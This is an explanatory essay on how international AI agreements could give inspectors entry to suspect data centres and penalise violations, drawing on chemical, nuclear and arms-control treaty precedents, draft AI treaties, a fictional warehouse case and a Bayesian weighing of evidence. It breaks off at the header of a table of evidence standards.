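# Inspecting suspect sites and penalising violations under international AI agreements

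## What inspections and sanctions are meant to do

Treaties that limit a dangerous technology usually include inspections and sanctions. Inspections let members find out whether one of them is breaking the rules, and sanctions are meant to deter violations. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear material have had some form of both for decades. AI has neither, and as of early December 2026 no AI agreement that gives inspectors a right of entry appears to be in force, although researchers have drafted treaty texts that would grant one. Claims about how an AI inspection would go therefore rest on those drafts, technical studies and the record of the older treaties, rather than on observation of an actual AI inspection.

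### From a rule to a penalty

A technology norm is an agreed rule, legally binding or not, about what people may build or do with a technology. Many norms consist only of a declaration, but an enforceable norm also needs substantial institutions and procedures.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, because no world legislature can impose a rule on a state. A state that stays out has no obligation to admit inspectors. When a state does join, its consent gives foreign inspectors their only right to enter its sites.

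A treaty binds governments, but companies own most of the machines used for AI. Each member therefore has to pass a national law that applies the ban to firms on its territory, with its own licences, reporting rules and penalties. Governments sometimes sign a treaty but never pass such a law. Inspectors in those countries may find that a site's owner has no legal duty to let them in.

Inspectors from the inspectorate, the international body that carries out inspections, gather the facts: they count machines, ask for missing records and note which seals are broken. The governing council, the group of member states that directs the inspectorate, rules on violations. The two jobs are separate because inspectors who also ruled on guilt would have to think about politics while they counted machines, and a state that acted on its own intelligence alone would be judging a rival on evidence nobody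 else could check. The drawback is that council members have allies and export orders to worry about, so they may still split their votes when a report is damning.

If the council makes a finding of non-compliance, a formal ruling that a state has broken the agreement, it is up to the other members to penalise that state. An inspectorate has no customs officers or banks, so only states can stop a shipment of chips, freeze an account or shut a company out of their markets. They also lose trade by doing so, so the severity of the penalty depends largely on how much loss they are willing to accept.

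Most inspections under such a treaty would involve no accusation. Inspectors would visit declared sites, which are places a state has reported under the agreement and opened to routine checks. They would visit on a schedule or at random and compare what they find with what the state reported. Routine inspections work well against cheating at declared sites but do nothing about cheating at places the state left off the list. Challenge inspections are meant to address that gap. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspect site, declared or not, made because of an alleged violation. It is also an accusation, and the accused state will wonder whether the accuser mainly wants to gather information about the site.

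Regimes need both routine and challenge inspections. Routine checks at declared sites push a cheating state towards undeclared ones, which only a challenge inspection can reach. Inspectors on a challenge visit, in turn, have little to compare their findings with unless they have years of routine data. Inspections can also clear innocent states. A closed building looks much the same to a satellite whatever goes on in it, so letting inspectors in may be the only way for a state to prove its innocence.

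### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The idea of pairing inspection with punishment is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. Two months later a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under-secretary of state, published a plan drawn up with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. They thought inspectors policing nationally run plants would always be a step behind. If the authority held a monopoly, any national enrichment plant would be a violation in itself, and nobody would have to argue about what its owner intended.

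Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, kept most of this and added penalties. Speaking to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, he called for swift and certain punishment for possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing one of the authority's plants or obstructing its work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto enforcement action, but Baruch insisted that no country be able to veto these punishments. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

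Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order. States would ban the weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. Moscow had some reason to object to Baruch's timetable, under which the Americans would have kept their monopoly for an unstated number of years while foreign inspectors toured Soviet territory, under an authority in which Washington could expect a friendly majority. The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union blocked it by vetoing the commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948, and tested its own bomb a year later.

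The Baruch Plan failed less over whether to allow inspections than over how far inspectors could go, who could punish violators, and when the United States would disarm. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of atomic plants and special investigations where suspicion arose, which is close to the modern division between routine and challenge inspections. But its proposal left punishment to the Security Council, where permanent members could veto it, and the majority of the UN Atomic Energy Commission found the offer far too weak.

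Acheson blamed the failure of the Baruch Plan on its punishment clause, which removed the veto over sanctions. He thought the clause would ruin any chance of Soviet agreement and add nothing in return, since no UN vote could discipline a great power that was ready to fight. Another explanation is that no wording would have worked, because Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and did not intend to stop while only the Americans had the bomb. The dates favour the second explanation, but Acheson's objection still holds, because removing a veto does not make anyone willing to enforce the ruling. The same problem applies to AI, where the two leading powers, the United States and China, are both permanent members of the Security Council.

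### Where AI stands in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to nothing on AI that comes close to what Baruch proposed. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November in Lima their leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to CCTV News's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations.

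During Xi's state visit to Washington that same week, the two countries committed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House and the Chinese State Council published nearly identical wording (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The main difference is that the American version uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, pointed out that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV News that, as he understood it, the incident channel was already running.

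Expectations for November were modest. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

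The leaders then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, but the readout records no joint decision on this. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He was inconsistent about the scope, referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to "major" operations, which would be very different rules.

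A third version, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This claim is best treated as unconfirmed, because the phrase appears in neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's account, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same gathering.

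None of the September wording, the Chinese readout or Bessent's account of Shenzhen mentions verification, inspections or penalties. If Bessent is right, the two countries have a technology norm on military AI that would be hard to check, because the human approval it calls for would happen inside command posts that neither side is likely to open. The incident channel lets one government question the other, but it does not require either to answer truthfully or give access to a site.

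Meanwhile, the United States relies on export controls, which don't need China's consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, the specialised processors used to train or run AI models. The new restrictions cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. Export controls can slow a rival down, but they can't be used to find out what the rival is doing with the chips it already has. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

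### A warehouse in State B

No real case exists, so the example below uses a fictional treaty, states and company. The physical quantities are realistic.

Suppose a treaty bans unmonitored training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and States A and B have joined it. A company in State B leases a warehouse that draws about 28 megawatts of electricity, enough for roughly 20,000 Nvidia H100-class AI chips. State A suspects that the company is running secret training there. The warehouse is now a suspect site, whether or not State B has declared it.

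A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. (Chip makers also quote operations per second, which is a speed. The treaty limit is a total, more like a distance.) What the run produces is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For today's language models there is a handy approximation:

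total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one in the training text. For each token, the chips do about six operations per weight. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, make a prediction, and about four work out how to correct the weights. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes almost exactly 10^24 operations. That is a small run by the standards of 2026, but about three times what OpenAI's GPT-3 took in 2020.

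The 28 megawatts can power about 20,000 H100 chips. Each chip uses about 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 once its share of the server, the network and the cooling is included. An H100 can perform around 10^15 operations a second at best, but chips spend much of a real training run waiting for data, so 40 per cent of that maximum is a fair assumption. The whole warehouse would therefore perform about 8 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate it would reach the treaty limit in 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours, and twenty times the limit within a month.

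The warehouse is far bigger than it needs to be to break the treaty, since about 320 such chips, drawing less than half a megawatt, would be enough to do so in three months. But the electricity figure can show only capacity. The same 20,000 chips might be answering customers' questions with a model trained legally years ago, or working through dozens of small training runs that each stay under the limit. These uses could look very much alike from outside the fence. The building might not hold AI chips at all, because other computing equipment also draws megawatts.

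Delay also helps the company, since a procedure that takes a month to get inspectors to the site would take about twenty times as long as the offence. The weights are even harder to track, because anyone with access can copy them like any other file. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each fill 140 gigabytes, which an ordinary ten-gigabit data line can transfer out of the building in about two minutes. Twenty thousand chips with their racks and cooling plant are much harder to move. To find out what those chips have been used for, State A needs somebody inside the warehouse, and whether it can send someone depends on what State B agreed to when it joined.

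## How a treaty gives inspectors the right to enter

State B can consent to an inspection of the warehouse in advance, by joining a treaty with an inspection clause, or at the time, in response to a request. If it does neither, the UN Security Council can order it to admit inspectors. Treaty drafters focus mostly on advance consent, because requests made at the time and Security Council orders tend to fail when a state has something to hide or a powerful ally.

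### Consent and compulsion

Article IX of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opened for signature in January 1993, is the broadest advance consent to inspection in force. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control, and that member must allow it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspection. A government that joins therefore agrees to inspections years before it knows which sites other members will want to see. If it later refuses entry, the refusal itself violates the treaty, and the other members can act on it without proving what the site contained.

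A member's advance consent to inspections ends if it leaves the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. If an AI treaty had the same rule, the warehouse could do about sixty times the banned amount of training during the notice period. But inspectors would keep their rights for those 90 days, and the notice would alert every other member.

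A government can invite foreign experts to inspect a building without a treaty, and Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves members free to arrange such visits among themselves. The United States and China could already do the same for a data centre, and could make the request through the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. An invitation suits a state that wants to clear its name quickly. But a guilty state will decline, and so may an innocent one with unrelated secrets in the building, so the accuser learns very little from a refusal.

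The Security Council can override a state's refusal to admit inspectors. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, its decisions bind every UN member once it has found a threat to international peace, and it used this power in 1991 to send weapons inspectors into Iraq. An order needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so the Council can impose inspections on a mid-sized state that no permanent member protects, but not on a data centre in the United States or China unless that country's government chooses not to veto the resolution. One proposal from the nuclear field is for the Council to agree in advance that nuclear inspectors will automatically receive wider inspection rights whenever they ask for them in a case of non-compliance. The permanent members would have to agree to this, and so far they haven't.

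### Which places inspectors can enter

Under the chemical convention, the right to inspect covers every building in the country, so a state gains no legal protection by leaving a site off its declarations. The United States and the Soviet Union granted each other much narrower access under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles. It opened only places that the two sides had listed. One was a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, where thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). The inspectors could weigh a vehicle big enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray it, but they had no right to move freely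 through the factory.

The START treaty of 1991, on long-range nuclear weapons, added checks for secret missile assembly, again at an agreed list of factories. To inspect anywhere else, one side could ask for a special visit, and the other could offer an alternative. Lists worked fairly well for missiles, which need big factories and test ranges that satellites can see. They would work less well for AI, because the 320 chips that could break the fictional treaty's limit in three months would fit in about ten server racks, which could be in the basement of an office block.

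The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has rights between these extremes. States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. The model agreement, in IAEA (2026), limits routine inspections to agreed points inside declared plants. For access beyond those points, inspectors need a special inspection, which the agency can seek when it considers the state's information inadequate.

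In 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from the agency's routine inspectors, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that widens access. How much it widens access depends on the place:

- On a declared nuclear site, the state has to admit inspectors to any building.
- At a declared research laboratory or equipment factory away from such a site, the state can plead that it is unable to admit them, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency some other way.
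- Anywhere else in the country, inspectors can ask to take environmental samples, such as swabs of dust that may hold traces of uranium. They can look around only if the samples leave the question open, and the state can offer a neighbouring location if it is unable to give access.

Sampling at a neighbouring site can reveal uranium enrichment because enrichment plants shed particles, but an AI training run sheds none. An AI treaty that copied this last provision would therefore give inspectors almost no useful access to undeclared sites.

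The protocol is also voluntary. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, counts eight states whose non-compliance came before the agency's board. None had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. The protocol may deter cheating, or states with something to hide may have avoided signing it. If the second explanation is even partly right, a drafter should put challenge inspections in the main treaty, so that no state can join without accepting them.

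### Who can start an inspection and who can stop it

Under the chemical convention, a member sends its request to the inspectorate's director-general and the governing council at the same time, and preparations begin at once. The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. To do so, three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Eleven members can therefore prevent the council from stopping the inspection by voting against, abstaining or being absent.

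The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the vote. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, but blocking the inspection still takes 31 votes because the threshold is a share of the full membership. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least nine of the 39 do not vote to block it.

The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, reproduced in a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), has the opposite rule. An inspection needs at least 30 yes votes from a 51-member council within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members can block it by voting no, abstaining or staying away. The two states in dispute can join the discussion but cannot vote, so if both sit on the council, 20 other members can block the inspection.

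Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it. Negotiators call this a "red light" procedure. The test ban treaty uses a "green light" procedure, in which an inspection needs 30 votes in favour. If about two fifths of each council voted for an inspection and everyone else voted against it, the chemical inspection would go ahead, with only 25 votes against, but the test ban inspection would not, with only 20 in favour. A government that doesn't want to offend anyone can abstain under either rule, but abstaining makes an inspection more likely under the chemical convention and less likely under the test ban treaty.

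Regional loyalty matters more under the test ban rule too. The treaty divides the 51 seats among six regional groups of seven to ten members each. Even the three smallest groups hold 22 seats, so any three groups voting together can block an inspection. China pushed for a high approval threshold during the negotiations. Nobody knows how the rule would work in practice, because the treaty has never come into force. The text published by the CTBTO, the test ban organisation in Vienna, requires all 44 listed states to ratify it first, and the United States and China are among those that have not. No state has used the chemical convention's challenge procedure either, but its voting rule is not the main reason.

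The nuclear agency can ask for a special inspection without any state making an accusation. Its staff can decide for themselves that a state's answers are inadequate, often with the help of intelligence from member states. This spares governments the diplomatic damage of a public accusation. However, the model agreement provides for access "in agreement with the State". If the state objects, it can take the dispute to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors and in some cases to arbitration, which could take months. If the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to act without delay, even while the dispute continues.

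The Board used that power against North Korea on 25 February 1993, when it declared access to two sites essential and urgent. North Korea refused. On 1 April the Board found that it could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material, and decided to report the country to the Security Council. This decision came only five weeks after the Board demanded access, but the inspectors still did not get into the sites.

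### Notice, refusals and limits on numbers

The chemical convention gives a state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its point of entry, usually an airport, and getting from there into the suspect site can take several more days. The Additional Protocol normally gives 24 hours. That drops to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, when inspectors are already on a nuclear site and want to see another building there. The test ban treaty is slower, allowing the team up to six days from the request to arrive and giving the host at least 24 hours' warning.

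A six-day wait is tolerable after a nuclear explosion, which leaves a damaged cavity underground that nobody can remove. But the warehouse could exceed the fictional treaty's limit four times over in that time. Even the chemical convention's timetable would give the warehouse's operators long enough to finish a banned run, copy the weights and wipe the machines. The two-hour rule is probably the closest to what AI needs, but it depends on having inspectors on the site already.

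None of these treaties lets a state refuse a properly authorised challenge inspection just because the site is secret. Under the chemical and test ban treaties, the host may still protect information unrelated to the accusation. It may also refuse an observer from the accusing state, but the inspectors' report must record the refusal. The test ban treaty also forbids the host from using its right to protect secrets to conceal a violation.

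Both treaties also include penalties meant to deter inspection requests made as a pretext for spying. Under the chemical convention, the council can consider making the accuser bear some of the cost of an abusive request. The test ban council can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. These penalties are heavier, even though other states can already block a frivolous request more easily under the test ban treaty.

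Some treaties also protect inspected countries by limiting the number of inspections. The INF Treaty gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10. New START, the 2010 successor to START, allowed 18 a year. A quota lets a government work out, before it signs, the most disruption and exposure it could face. The chemical convention and the test ban treaty set no yearly limit. But under the test ban treaty, no member has to accept two inspections at once, and each can last up to 130 days with an extension, so a country could host fewer than three full-length inspections a year.

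### The draft AI treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, has produced the most detailed challenge-inspection clauses for AI. In September 2025 its president and its founder published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. A draft treaty to prevent this went online with the book. In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the warehouse example.

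The clause is paragraph 3 of Article X in both versions, and most of its terms are the same. A challenge inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Any member can request one, and the council can propose one itself based on members' pooled intelligence. The host country has to grant access within 24 hours of the call. Meanwhile, foreign officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would make it hard to remove 20,000 chips, but it would not stop the operators from sending the weights out by cable. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

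Both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The drafts provide for lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent delay if governments vet the names in advance. If a government could instead reject each team just before it left, it could delay the inspection indefinitely. The treaty text should settle this point, as the chemical convention does by having the director-general choose the team.

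The two versions differ most in the vote needed to approve an inspection. The version of Article X that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It* requires a majority of the treaty's Executive Council. The November paper requires consensus, and its council starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself or a friendly country. Restoring majority voting would not remove this veto until the council had at least three members, because a majority of two is two.

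Scher and colleagues give the two countries this much control because they think that no agreement is viable without both, and that powerful states will join only if it serves their security and economic interests. A small council can also make decisions faster. Challenge inspections are only one of the safeguards in their draft. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility, which is monitored continuously without a council vote each time. The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, and would receive everything the inspectorate learned. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", up to sabotage and military strikes, which the council would review.

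These reasons explain why Washington and Beijing might sign, but they are a weaker defence of the veto, because a challenge inspection matters most when other tools have found something suspicious and cannot identify it. Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a hidden cluster in China, and China refuses an inspection. The United States would have learned little, and it could not treat the refusal as a violation, since the draft gives China the right to withhold consent. Its remaining options under the draft would mostly be pressure or force, based on evidence that only its own agencies have seen. Scher and colleagues themselves argue that without a "credible threat of detection" members may fear that their rivals will cheat, and the veto weakens that threat for the two countries whose cheating would matter most.

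There is also evidence that the two countries can accept a stronger rule. Both joined the chemical convention in 1997, which gives neither of them a veto over challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues cite that convention as their model but reverse its default. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless the convention's council blocks it, while theirs needs every council member to agree. The precedent is limited, though, because a 1998 US law lets the president refuse a chemical inspection on national security grounds, and AI data centres probably matter more to both governments than chemical plants do. The two countries may only accept a treaty that gives them a veto. If so, they would rely on continuous monitoring and intelligence to catch each other's violations, and challenge inspections would mainly apply to other countries.

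Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would find it hard to join an AI treaty because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

The main options differ as follows:

| Clause | Sites covered | Who can ask | Who decides | Notice | Grounds for refusal | Yearly limit |
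|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention | Any place under a member's control | Any member | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members stop it | 12 hours before arrival in the country | None for the visit as a whole | None |
| Nuclear special inspection | Places beyond routine access | The IAEA | The IAEA and the state; the Board can demand urgent access | As soon as possible after consultation | State can dispute the need for access | None |
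| Additional Protocol | Declared nuclear sites; narrower access elsewhere | The IAEA | The IAEA | 24 hours, or two on a site under inspection | Inability to give access, away from nuclear sites | None |
| Test ban treaty (not in force) | Any area under a member's control | Any member | At least 30 of 51 members | 24 hours before arrival in the country | None once the council approves | One inspection at a time |
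| INF Treaty (ended 2019) | Listed missile sites | The other party | No vote | 16 hours before arrival in the country | None | 20, then 15, then 10 |
| AI draft, book version | Any suspected site | Any member, or the council | Majority of the council | Access within 24 hours | None, but the host approves inspectors | 20 |
| AI draft, November 2025 | Any suspected site | Any member, or the council | Every council member | Access within 24 hours | Veto for council members; the host approves inspectors | 20 |

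### Who supplies the inspectors

A treaty must also specify whose inspectors may enter. The inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the rival government, whereas chemical inspectors work for an international organisation. In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues published an analysis of an Uppsala University database that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-country treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and used an international body in 4.9 per cent. In treaties with more members, the parties used an international body in 47.4 per cent of cases.

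The likely explanation is partly the number of inspection arrangements needed. Two countries form one pair, but the 193 members of the chemical convention form 18,528, and no one could organise mutual inspections for that many. Findings from a neutral body are also harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. Still, more than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties had no such body, so the figures don't show that an AI treaty with many members must have one. The figures also cover only what negotiators agreed to, which may be a poor guide to what caught cheats.

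The choice is awkward for AI because a treaty would probably have many members but depend on two, the United States and China. The November draft creates an international technical body, but inspectors representing those two countries would both have to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP, wherever it took place. The book version relies more on the treaty's own agency, whose officials would carry out the challenge inspections.

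Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as its main tool and site visits as a backup. In their data, international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. They also propose that an unexplained anomaly in computing activity should automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. This goes further than the nuclear agency's power to act on its own, and it could help where the suspect has a powerful ally. But members would have to agree on the trigger beforehand, and many buildings that comply with the rules draw 28 megawatts. With a cap of 20 inspections a year, a badly chosen trigger could use up a country's whole quota on false alarms.

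They also found ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote monitoring. All ten were in two-country treaties, and they conclude that such a clause would be new in a multilateral one. That conclusion seems too strong, because Scher and colleagues point to similar language in Article IV of the test ban treaty. Both draft AI agreements ban interference, and challenge inspections would need such a ban, because a country that could lawfully blind satellites could stop its rivals from gathering the evidence to request an inspection.

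### The clause for the warehouse

Suppose the drafters of the fictional treaty combined the chemical convention's sites and voting rule with the 24-hour deadline in the AI drafts. The clause might read:

> Any member may request a challenge inspection of any place, declared or not, under another member's jurisdiction or control by submitting credible information about an unmonitored training run above 10^24 FLOP. The other member shall give inspectors access within 24 hours of receiving the request, unless three quarters of all council members vote within the first 12 hours to stop the inspection. The two members concerned shall not vote.

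State A could ask to enter the warehouse under this clause whether or not State B had declared it. The clause would apply even though the company only leases the building and its owners live abroad, because the warehouse is on State B's territory. State B could not veto the request, and its allies could block the inspection only with the votes of three quarters of the council.

The 24-hour deadline would help only in some cases. If the company started a new run when the request arrived, its chips could do about 70 per cent of the banned amount of computation before inspectors were due. If it had started a month earlier, it would already be far over the limit. State A would therefore want to file quickly, but the clause requires credible information, and so far State A has only an electricity reading and a suspicion.

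## Deciding whether the evidence justifies an inspection

State A's electricity reading shows only that the warehouse could run about 20,000 AI chips. To make a convincing request, State A needs some evidence of what the company is doing with them, but most of its available sources are better for finding chips than for learning how anyone uses them.

### What could raise suspicion

Satellite images can show a new substation, rows of cooling units and heat coming off a roof, but not what the chips inside are computing. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100-class chips would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. The warehouse is therefore large enough to find, but a site with 320 chips, which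 could also break the limit, might not be.

Electricity data can show how a site's power use changes over time. A long training run tends to draw power steadily for weeks, while a site that answers customers' questions often draws more when they are awake. But cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and an operator who knew what State A was looking for could disguise the pattern by giving idle chips pointless work. The most accurate readings come from the local grid company, which may answer to the government under suspicion.

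Chip sales records can show who first bought 20,000 chips, because only a few companies make them. The chips are harder to trace after that, since buyers can resell them, smuggle them or use shell companies to hide their ownership.

The records are more useful alongside a state's own declarations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require members to update their register of chip clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If a company bought 20,000 chips and its government declared 12,000, the government would have to explain the other 8,000. It couldn't just say they had broken, because the draft counts broken chips as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. The gap might be a clerical error. Deliberately underreporting chips would itself break the treaty, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a model.

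Intercepted messages can reveal what people intend, which images and sales records rarely do. But they are easy to misread, and a government that quotes one in public reveals which channel it is monitoring, so its rival can stop using it.

In practice, a case for inspection would probably combine several weak pieces of evidence. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop in which 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional case. In the scenario, an American paediatrician reports that a worker, whose name she doesn't know, told her his factory was making "gas warfare agents". In an intercepted call, two managers argue about a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order, including an ingredient of nerve agents. Infrared images show unusual activity at night. Each piece of evidence could have an innocent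 explanation, but together they persuade the US president to request an inspection.

### Whistleblowers

An employee of the company could tell State A directly that a secret training run was under way. But the employee could be mistaken, hold a grudge or be working for a rival government. A useful report would therefore contain details that others can check, such as dates, chip counts and the names of the people in charge.

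Scher and colleagues would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, and that person's family and close associates. Their draft bans dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation, cancels confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports, and makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation of the treaty. People could report anonymously, and treaty members would have to offer them asylum and safe passage. Scher and colleagues included these clauses because nuclear safeguards agreements don't protect informants from their own governments. They also expect some people on a secret project to be frightened of what they are building.

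The ban on retaliation would probably work best against companies. A government running the secret project itself has already broken the treaty and may be willing to break it again by retaliating. In that case asylum matters more, although the employee has to get out of the country first. Two US laws set precedents for taking such people in. One from 1949 provided for up to a hundred defectors and their immediate families each year, and one from 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

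Offering asylum also gives people a reason to invent a story, as would cash rewards, which Scher and colleagues mention as an option but leave out of their draft. An agreement should therefore protect people who report in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong, but treat their reports as unproven until someone has checked them.

### How much one indicator is worth

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much new evidence should change a probability. Suppose that 2 per cent of sites like the warehouse are violating the treaty. State A's indicator, a power reading that looks like a long training run, flags 80 per cent of violating sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones. These figures are invented because nobody has measured real ones.

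Out of 10,000 such sites, 200 are violators and 9,800 are innocent. The indicator flags 160 of the violators and 490 of the innocent sites, so the chance that a flagged site is a violator is 160 out of 650, or about 25 per cent. The chance is this low, even with a fairly good indicator, because innocent sites far outnumber violators.

The same sum is quicker with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of violators flagged ÷ share of innocent sites flagged)

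The odds that a site is in violation start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The indicator flags violators 16 times as often as innocent sites, so one flag raises the odds to 16 to 49, which is again a probability of about 25 per cent.

Suppose that an employee also reports a secret training run, and that such reports are as reliable as the power reading. The odds of a violation rise by another factor of 16, to 256 to 49, which is a probability of about 84 per cent. The sites flagged by both indicators would include 128 violators and about 25 innocent sites.

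That calculation works only if the two indicators are independent, meaning that an innocent site flagged by one is no more likely than any other innocent site to be flagged by the other. Chip sales records would not be independent of power use, because a lawful AI data centre buys a lot of chips and also draws a lot of steady power, so both indicators would flag it.

Two reports from the same person are not independent. Suppose the employee also talks to a journalist, who publishes the story. An analyst who counted the article as a third independent piece of evidence would raise the probability from 84 to 99 per cent. But if the employee made the story up, the article is wrong too, so the probability should stay at 84 per cent. This mistake is easy to make when intelligence services share reports without saying where they came from.

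The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 0.2 per cent of such sites were violators, one hit would raise the probability of a violation to about 3 per cent, and a second would raise it to 34 per cent. State A should count misses as well. With the original starting figure, if it checked a second independent indicator after the first hit and found nothing, the probability would fall from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent.

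### Enough to look and enough to punish

How sure State A needs to be before inspecting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a violator does nine times as much harm as inspecting an innocent site, an inspection is worthwhile once the chance of a violation passes 10 per cent. For penalties, the balance could easily be reversed. If punishing an innocent state does nine times as much harm as letting a guilty one go unpunished, the council should wait until it is 90 per cent sure. On these figures, State A could justify an inspection after one hit, but two hits wouldn't justify a penalty.

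An inspection also produces new evidence, which a penalty doesn't. If the site turns out to be compliant, the inspectors can report that and end the inspection, whereas mistaken sanctions may ruin companies and give the accused state a reason to leave the treaty.

The case for requiring little evidence is weaker if inspections do a lot of damage. A rival could use them to steal model weights or harass a competitor. The better a site can protect unrelated secrets during an inspection, the less evidence a treaty needs to require beforehand.

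Existing and proposed rules use a range of standards:

| Standard | Where it appears | What it allows |
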